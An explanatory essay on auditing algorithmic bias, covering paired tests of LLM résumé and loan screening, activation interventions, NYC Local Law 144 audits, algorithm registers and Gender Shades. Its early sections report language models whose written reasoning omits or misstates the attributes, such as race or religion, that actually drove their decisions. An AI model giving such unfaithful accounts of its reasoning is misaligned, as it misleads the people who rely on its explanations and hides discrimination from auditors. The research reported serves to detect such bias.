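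One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with an engineering degree, a military background and about 20 years of experience. The candidate got an interview when named Tamika Williams, because "the core IT skills are transferable", but not when named Todd Baker, partly for lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either reason would seem sound to someone who read it alone, so only a paired test exposes the influence of the name.

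Next, Karvonen and Marks intervened in the internals of four models whose weights are publicly available. They recorded the models' activations on a separate set of invented cases, and subtracted the average for one group from the average for the other. The result, after rescaling, is a direction u along which the model's internal representation of the two groups differs. While a model was screening résumés, they replaced each set of activations v with:

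v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the candidate's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The formula moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of v unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and sex together, at every layer.

With Meta's details in the prompt, removing the race direction cut the average racial gap from 11.6 points to under one in Mistral Small 24B, and from 10.3 to under one in Gemma 3 12B. When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, a proxy for race, the models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory by 2.4 to 7.6 points. Removing the race direction shrank these gaps too, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

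This is much better evidence of what drove the decisions than anything in the written reasoning, but an auditor needs white-box access to obtain it. The intervention was also less precise than the small remaining gaps suggest. Before it, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted 67% of all candidates. Closing the gap can't explain a rise above both original rates, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 73% to 69%, while the other three models lost about one point or less.

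### Which other influences go unmentioned?

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look at race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that it could find influences nobody had thought of. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. Software then rewrites each application in two versions, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it, and submits both to the model under test. An attribute counts as an unmentioned bias if it meets two conditions:

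- It changes the acceptance rate by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for the number of attributes tested.
- The reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Every model had at least one unmentioned bias, and the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For loans they found:

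| Attribute that raised the approval rate | Models affected, out of seven | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Belonging to an ethnic or racial minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |

Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the last row, judged a pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

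Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such attributes far more often, with one race-related attribute appearing in the reasoning of 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, in loan cases it often added that the attribute was irrelevant, and the method counts even a dismissal as a mention. The method can therefore leave a model off its list even if the model acts on an attribute that its reasoning dismisses, and Arcuschin and colleagues accept that Grok's underlying biases still exist.

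To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to be biased in 80 test cases. The method caught 85% of the biases that the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all those it stated openly. But it can only find attributes that the first language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their statistical tests are strict. Strict tests do miss some biases, but they don't make the measured effects too small. If anything, the effects that pass tend to be overestimates. The models tested in both studies are now old, so the exact gaps may not apply to current ones.

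Reasoning that never mentions race or sex may still contain signs of bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined 257 samples of reasoning from tests of gender bias. Some were logically correct but ended in a biased answer, and in others the answer contradicted the reasoning. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports that reasoning habits that seem neutral, above all overthinking, help predict which answers will be biased. An auditor could use such signs to choose cases for a paired test, but they can't prove whether an individual decision was biased.

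### Do explanations help people notice discrimination?

A person who reviews a model's recommendations might notice bias that the model's developers missed. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 people in the United States. Each participant saw 10 loan applicants with a model's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The researchers had built the model to be biased, and it predicted on-time repayment for three in five men but only two in five women. Some participants could see the applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

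More than half of the participants also received an explanation, a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. Compared with people who had no chart, they responded as follows:

| Measure | Gender visible | Only the university visible |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model was fair | Fell | No significant change |
| Share who disagreed with the model because it was unfair | Rose by 33 points | No significant change |
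| Share of women they expected to repay on time | Fell by 13 points | Fell by 7 points |
| Share of men they expected to repay on time | No significant change | No significant change |

The chart helped people notice open discrimination but not discrimination through a proxy. In both cases it made their own judgements less fair to women. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues suspect that the chart helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants who saw that a women's college counted against an applicant concluded that it was not a good college. Participants' accuracy also rose, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid on time less often, which meant that copying the model's bias would improve accuracy.

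Before judging 10 more applicants, all participants learned that the model failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. In this group, people who had the chart raised the share of women they expected to repay by 10 percentage points, and many more of them recognised that the model was unfair. People without the chart also came to see the model as unfair, but their decisions did not change significantly.

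A figure from an outcome comparison and a table linking the proxy to sex helped, but neither was in the explanation. Even so, people who had the chart and all this information made decisions no fairer than people who had neither, because the information roughly cancelled the harm the chart had done. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Professional loan officers might be more sceptical than these online volunteers, who earned about $15 an hour and had no stake in the loans.

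In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a newer experiment on parole decisions, participants received explanations designed to highlight racial bias in a system's recommendations. They became better at denying parole to people who went on to reoffend, though their overall accuracy barely changed. But the explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, and racial bias was harder to suppress than sex bias. This fits the loan experiment reasonably well. Information about fairness can improve some decisions, but people may still rely on the system too much.

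People's opinions of a system are an even weaker guide. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which people judged fairness mainly by whether the outcome was favourable, and tended to call a negative decision unfair whatever explanation came with it. In another study, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the system as unfair. A lender could therefore get better results in customer surveys by adding explanations, without treating anyone better. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should instead aim to lead people to regard a system as fair only if it is.

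### What can explanations contribute to an audit?

Explanations are most useful for finding errors in a single case, which group statistics such as approval rates cannot reveal. Suppose Hill has paid off most of his debts and now spends 2% of his income on them, but the lender's records still show 10%. With the correct figure, he would have 41 points and get the loan. If the explanation gives the recorded figure, he will know exactly what to dispute. The mistake may have nothing to do with race.

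Explanations can also show that a model uses an input it should not. Deck and colleagues accept this use of explanations where people already agree on which inputs are legitimate. In some image recognition tasks, for example, researchers have used importance scores to check that a model relies on the right part of the picture. Lending decisions are harder to check this way because ZIP code or occupation may be partly legitimate.

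Comparing counterfactuals from many refusals can also show whether refused applicants in one group would have to change more than those in another to be approved. If two people have the same income and debts but only one lives in Eastside, their scores differ by 12 points, so the Eastside resident needs $12,000 more income to get the same loan. An impact ratio does not measure this difference because it only counts refusals.

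Explanations mainly help an auditor looking for proxies decide where to start. Importance scores for a few hundred refusals would provide a ranked list of inputs to test. At Harbour, occupation might appear near the top for dental hygienists. Reyes's letter is a poorer guide because it gives only the principal reasons. It could accurately name length of residence and still leave out the input that an auditor most needs to test.

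## What happened when New York City required bias audits to be published?

The reasons in Ana Reyes's refusal letter concerned only her, so they could not reveal a gap between men and women. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it every year and to publish a summary of the results, so that anyone can see how the software treats different groups.

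The city passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency that enforces it, delayed the start twice while it wrote the implementing rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, which took effect on July 5, 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues call the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

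### What does Local Law 144 require?

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight can therefore argue that it needs no audit.

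An employer that uses a covered tool must meet three requirements. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit prominently on its website. It must also tell candidates in New York City that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

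The auditor compares outcomes by calculating an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

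The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men can keep using it if the employer publishes the figures. The fines, from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, cover missing audits, summaries and notices. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other bodies enforce them, including the city's Commission on Human Rights. Wright and colleagues describe the law's theory as informed choice, in which job seekers can avoid employers with biased tools, giving employers and vendors a reason to use fairer ones.

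### Why can't anyone interpret an employer's silence?

Informed choice depends on employers publishing information. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they do not prove that a single employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing, and they differ a good deal in their legal consequences:

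| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but is withholding the results | Yes |
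| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, since the place must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that have complied but cannot tell whether the others have broken the law, because only the employer knows whether it has a covered tool. Even if two companies use the same software, only one might need an audit, because their managers could give its score different weight. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is not covered.

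An employer with bad results may take a greater legal risk by complying than by staying silent. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring that lawsuit, and no federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for results they publish under a local law.

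This could distort the published results. Suppose 60 employers have tools with good ratios and 40 have tools with bad ones. If ten of the first group and one of the second publish their audits, a reader will see ten good reports out of eleven and may conclude that bias is rare. Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule.

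A longer search found more reports but did not solve the problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. Academics worked on their study, *Auditing the Audits*, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on the issue. By early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports posted by 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position, and none dealt only with promotions.

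They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications. Such software often ranks or screens candidates but may do nothing that the law covers, so the gap is not a rate of violations.

The published reports were also hard to find and keep track of. The city keeps no central collection, and employers posted their audits in different formats and in different parts of their websites. Some replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, erasing the previous year's record. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they could save it, so they had to leave it out of their data. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. A missing successor could mean that the employer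 skipped the yearly audit, stopped using the tool or moved the page.

### What did the published audits measure?

The rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, including data on different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit even if little or none of the data came from its own applicants. An applicant who finds the report on that employer's website would probably still assume that it describes how the employer's software treats its applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer's own applicants, and for 62% of the audits they could not identify the job.

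Pooling can conceal gaps, as it did at pymetrics, and it also makes shared results look like independent evidence. Reports on HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, so a reader who saw all four might think that four separate audits had reached similar conclusions.

Some audits used no real applicants. If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the rules permit "test data", which they define only as data that did not come from actual use of the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data and 75% used historical data, while the source was unclear in 9%. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. If every score is drawn at random from the same range, about half of each group scores above the median, so every ratio is close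 to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Even with genuine data, an impact ratio measured at the median can understate the disparity in who gets selected. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and 55% of men and 45% of women score above the overall median. The impact ratio is 0.82. But an employer with hundreds of applicants may interview only the top 5%, which would include about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, a ratio of 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, since employers use different cut-offs.

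Each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the most selected one. Suppose the selection rates are 90% for a tiny group, 60% for a large group and 45% for a third. The third group's ratio is 0.75 if the auditor ignores the tiny group when choosing the comparison, and 0.50 otherwise.

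### How much bias did the audits report?

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can happen even when low ratios are rare, because an audit reports many ratios and some groups are small enough for chance to produce a low one. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' smaller sample were above 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% probability of falling below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one that did.

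They also counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, and 23% of these sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the sets with a low ratio compared the sexes alone. In 41% of them, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups did well or badly. The figures therefore give some grounds for investigating particular tools for racial bias, but they do not show that half the audited tools are biased.

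Employers and vendors were less cautious about favorable results. One dashboard marked every result green, meaning "clear", based on test data alone. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of the people the tools had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

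### How much could missing data change the results?

Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out how much including them could change the results. Gerchick and colleagues worked this out themselves.

Their method considers the extreme cases. Take one group, and let *a* be the number of its known applicants, *s* the number of those selected and *x* the number of people whose group nobody recorded. If all *x* people belonged to this group and the tool rejected every one of them, the group's selection rate would be as low as possible. If they all belonged to it and the tool selected every one, the rate would be as high as possible:

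s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the top group gives a range for the impact ratio. Suppose that an auditor knows of 50 applicants from a group, of whom the tool selected 30, that 20 more people are unclassified, and that the top group's rate is 0.65:

| What is assumed about the 20 people | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
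| The auditor leaves them out, as in a published audit | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60 | 0.92 |
| All belong to the group and were rejected | 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 | 0.66 |
| All belong to the group and were selected | 50 ÷ 70 = 0.71 | 1.10 |

The published ratio of 0.92 comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but the data are also consistent with a ratio that clearly fails it. If the ratio were 1.10, this group would have a higher rate than the group now at the top. Under the law's definition, its ratio would then be 1 and the other group's would be 0.91.

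When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unclassified applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, because unclassified people are unlikely to all belong to one group. The researchers therefore also divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. If the group in the example made up a fifth of the known applicants, it would receive 4 of the 20, and its ratio would lie between 0.85 and 0.97. This assumption lowered the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 to 28%. But people who withhold their race may not resemble those who state it, so 28% is not necessarily closer to the truth than 70%.

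Neither calculation gives a strict limit, because both hold the top group's rate fixed even though some of the people with missing data may belong to that group. For the smallest groups, the method mostly shows that the published figure is uninformative. Many audits included very few or no Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants, so even a small amount of missing data would allow their ratios to take almost any value.

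Auditors could easily narrow these ranges without asking anyone's race. They know what the tool decided about the unclassified people, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they publish it. Suppose the tool selected 12 of the 20 unclassified people and rejected 8. The group's selection rate is lowest if only the 8 rejected people belong to it (30 ÷ 58) and highest if only the 12 selected people do (42 ÷ 62). The ratio must then lie between about 0.80 and 1.04, a range less than 60% as wide as the original.

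### Why did the state find so many more problems than the city?

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first" and said that it had received few complaints.

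Six months later, on December 2, 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was ineffective. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of its findings. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, which advises employers on the law, has a similar interest, but its account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

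DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations, but the gap is too large to be just a difference in judgment. A simple explanation is that DCWP judged the audits without using its formal workbook for such investigations or consulting the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, although both were available to it.

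The choice of companies may matter more than the quality of the review. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, which had listed employers with published audits. It was therefore checking companies that had tried to comply, and the list excluded any employer that had published no audit because it had decided its tool was not covered.

For everyone else, the agency relied on complaints, and it received only two about automated hiring tools during the audit period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). This was partly because complaints were hard to file. When the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and called 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The agency's website also did not explain how to file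 a complaint about these tools.

Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. The city relied on complaints to find employers that had failed to make the required disclosures. Candidates can complain only if they know or suspect that software assessed their application, and they usually learn this from the notice the law requires. An employer that wrongly decides its tool is not covered will send no notice, so its candidates have no reason to call.

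The Comptroller's office found that the law allowed DCWP to enforce it proactively, but that the agency had rarely done so. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative.

In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look into some.

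These refusals weaken the agency's defence. An agency that waits for complaints, and does not ask why it gets almost none, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

### Has enforcement changed in 2026?

The agency's commissioner is now Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that a new research division will help it pursue investigations that depend on data. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation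 and protections* (2026) described an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

All this makes action under Local Law 144 more likely, but a law firm's warning to its clients is not evidence that any has been taken. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The Comptroller's office, which could see the agency's files, found that enforcement actions had been rare and that the agency had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems.

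The rules are not about to change either. The agency's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, includes nothing on automated hiring tools. Local Law 25 of 2026 (text on intro.nyc) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend Local Law 144. A bill introduced in May would create an office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, Hoodline reported.

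Stricter enforcement would help with some of the law's problems but leave others untouched, because much of what made the published audits uninformative is legal:

| Problem | Where the failure lies | Could DCWP fix it under the present rules? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer wrongly treats its tool as not covered | Disclosure | Yes, but it would have to investigate employers that have published nothing |
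| An employer narrowly avoids the definition | Disclosure | No |
| A new report replaces last year's | Disclosure | No, since employers need to post only the latest one |
| The report omits the date when the employer first used the tool, as 86% of audits did | Disclosure | Yes, the date is compulsory |
| The data come from other employers | Audit design | No |
| Applicants' race or sex is missing | Audit design | No, if the auditor states how many |
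| The audit shows a large gap and the employer changes nothing | Audit design | No, because there is no pass mark |
| Complaints go to the wrong agency | Enforcement | Yes, and it has promised to |

Gerchick and colleagues propose that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place. Applicants could then find the reports, and employers could no longer overwrite them. But a register alone would not end null compliance, because an employer that believed its tool was not covered would not register an audit. Such a law would also need a definition of covered tools that does not depend on how much weight managers say they give to a score.

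## When does publishing information lead an organisation to change?

Local Law 144 required employers to publish audits but did not require anyone to act on them. Some published findings have still been followed by large changes within months, while others have had no effect visible to outsiders.

Little research explains why publishing information leads an organisation to change. In 2023, Valderrama and colleagues reviewed the evidence on algorithmic transparency in government. Many of the studies they found examined how to disclose information or how transparent a system was, but what happened afterwards remained "largely unaddressed". The evidence on results came mainly from case studies and experiments with invented scenarios, and they found no study of the effects of audits in the public sector.

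### How complete are governments' lists of their algorithms?

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, usually with a short description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites one count of 69 repositories worldwide in 2024 and another of 34 registers in the EU in 2025.

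New York City publishes an annual list of algorithmic tools used by its agencies under Local Law 35 of 2021. Agencies must report a tool if it uses machine learning or a similar method, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public. The list for 2025, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), contains 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier and 31 in 2022. Nineteen agencies reported these tools, and another 39 took part but reported none.

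Some of those zeros may be wrong. Agencies certify their own reports, and the technology office cannot independently verify all of them, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), a summary of a council hearing. In August 2026 the state Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how the city governs its use of AI. He told City & State that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns about them (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The technology office correctly replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, but this does not address the criticism.

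New York State's first inventory appears even less complete. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported using AI in a way that could directly affect the public, and journalists found that it omitted several high-profile programmes (New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026)).

Public bodies in the United Kingdom publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The scheme was voluntary when it began in 2021, and it had produced about six records by spring 2024. The government then made it compulsory for central departments. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), on the UK government's Data in government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in 2026.

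The order clearly helped, but not immediately. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to comply, told the Open Government Partnership that an agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their records. A parliamentary committee found that there was still only "a relative handful" of records in January 2025, according to Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025).

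The published records give a less complete account of the use of data and algorithms in central government services than the "full picture" described in the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The target the Service met at the end of 2025 covered only tools that departments had identified by March of that year, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. Nobody outside a department reviews its records. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) points out that a department can use a tool without registering it and face no formal consequences.

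The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is much larger. It grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to a letter from the Dutch government (2025) to parliament, and it listed 1,424 in the spring of 2026. Members of parliament had complained about slow progress and asked whether registration should become a legal duty.

Figures from individual agencies show why they were worried. According to a finance ministry text on berthub.eu, the tax authority at one point had 84 algorithms in the category for impactful systems but had dealt with only 39 of them. Those 39 produced 35 entries, because one entry can cover several algorithms. A task force at the agency that administers business subsidies found 38 algorithms in use there. The Dutch government reported that the agency had 13 entries in the register, though some of the 38 algorithms may not have needed one.

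### Has anyone corrected a biased tool because of a register?

No entry in any of these three registers is known to have led to the correction of a biased tool. This is only weak evidence that registers have no effect, because an official who has to describe a tool may notice a fault and fix it without the published entry showing this. But there are good reasons to expect few corrections.

One reason publishing information can fail to change an organisation is that the published entries rarely contain what readers need to judge whether a model is biased. New York's child welfare agency has used a model since 2018 to choose about 3,000 of its 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra quality review. The model ranks cases by the likelihood that a child will suffer severe harm. The published entry describes the model's purpose, its inputs and the 815,284 past records used to train it. According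 to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The entry has no error rate and no comparison by race, so a reader might object to ranking families this way but could not tell whether the ranking was biased.

It is also unclear how many people read the entries. The Dutch government's *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) identified nine groups of expected users, including citizens, journalists, regulators and researchers, but that list doesn't show how many of them read the entries. In the summer of 2025, New York's technology office held four meetings about its list in Queens libraries, and between 10 and 30 people came to each.

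Those meetings led the office to ask agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and to add questions about how autonomously each tool works and how often staff use it. Australia may offer a similar example. In February 2026 researchers found that many federal agencies' compulsory statements about their use of AI were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)). A month later the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a central register of the statements, though the timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused it. Both changes improved disclosure but left the algorithms unchanged.

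A 2017 ordinance requires Seattle to publish which surveillance technology it uses or plans to buy, invite public comment and get the city council's approval before acquiring any. Residents who spot a problem can therefore raise it with council members before they vote. The city must also report regularly on the technology's effects on different groups. The researcher Burcu Baykurt, whose comparison Valderrama and colleagues summarise, thinks Seattle's approach improves on New York's, which at the time involved the public very little and produced a directory that quickly went out of date. But Baykurt doubts that either approach is enough when a weak city government depends on a powerful supplier.

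New York's council has passed laws that might give the public somewhere to complain. They require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the city's tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall had budgeted six positions by late summer but, as City & State reported in September, had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### Did naming companies make face analysis more accurate?

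The best-known evidence that publishing information leads organisations to change comes from tests of commercial software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They needed no special access, because the companies sold these products to anyone. Every product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

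Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined:

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for everyone, August 2018 |
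|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in 2018 had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The products that the first study left out now performed worse than those of all three companies.

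The table does not establish that being named caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first test, so their progress cannot be compared with that of the other three companies. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, and all five products may have been getting better.

Judging by the August figures, Amazon probably improved less than Microsoft did. To match Microsoft's gain of 19.3 points, it would have had to start with an error rate of about 51% for darker-skinned women, slightly worse than tossing a coin. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the companies at random, and Microsoft may have been investing more in the technology. Valderrama and colleagues also note that the study does not establish that the audit caused the changes.

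The companies also knew what kind of photograph the test used, so some of the improvement may be specific to well-lit official portraits. The test did not measure how the products perform on blurred security footage, for example.

Publicity probably made a difference. The new versions appeared within months and improved most for the group that the audit had singled out, while the two companies that had escaped attention had not fixed the same fault. But the audit did not act as a general deterrent, because it did not prompt other companies to check their own products.

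Publicly naming companies did not work as quickly the second time. When the follow-up audit appeared in January 2019, Amazon attacked its methods, objecting among other things that the researchers had not used the latest version of the company's software. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition service in June 2020, but mass protests against police violence were under way by then, so the audit was at most one influence.

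In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Raji said that *Gender Shades* had named companies to start a public conversation, and added, "It's a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry." The article suggests that face analysis was an unusually easy subject for this, because people can look at the photographs and understand the mistakes. Bias in interest rates is harder to picture, so an audit of Harbour Credit would probably get less attention than one of a product that mistakes women for men.

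### What followed the tests of Facebook's job advertisements?

In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook and asked for them to be shown to adults in the United Kingdom, without targeting men or women. Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of the audience each advertisement reached. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

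The test showed that the sorting happened after the advertiser had made its choices, but the testers could see only who received each advertisement, not why. Facebook's software predicts which users are likely to respond, and it may have learned from past behaviour that men click on advertisements for mechanics more often. The test could not separate this explanation from others, such as competition from advertisers who were paying more to reach women.

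Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. Its parent company, Meta, later pointed out that it did not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. Neither reply contradicts the finding. The first roughly explains how the gap might arise, and the second concerns targeting by gender, which Global Witness had not done.

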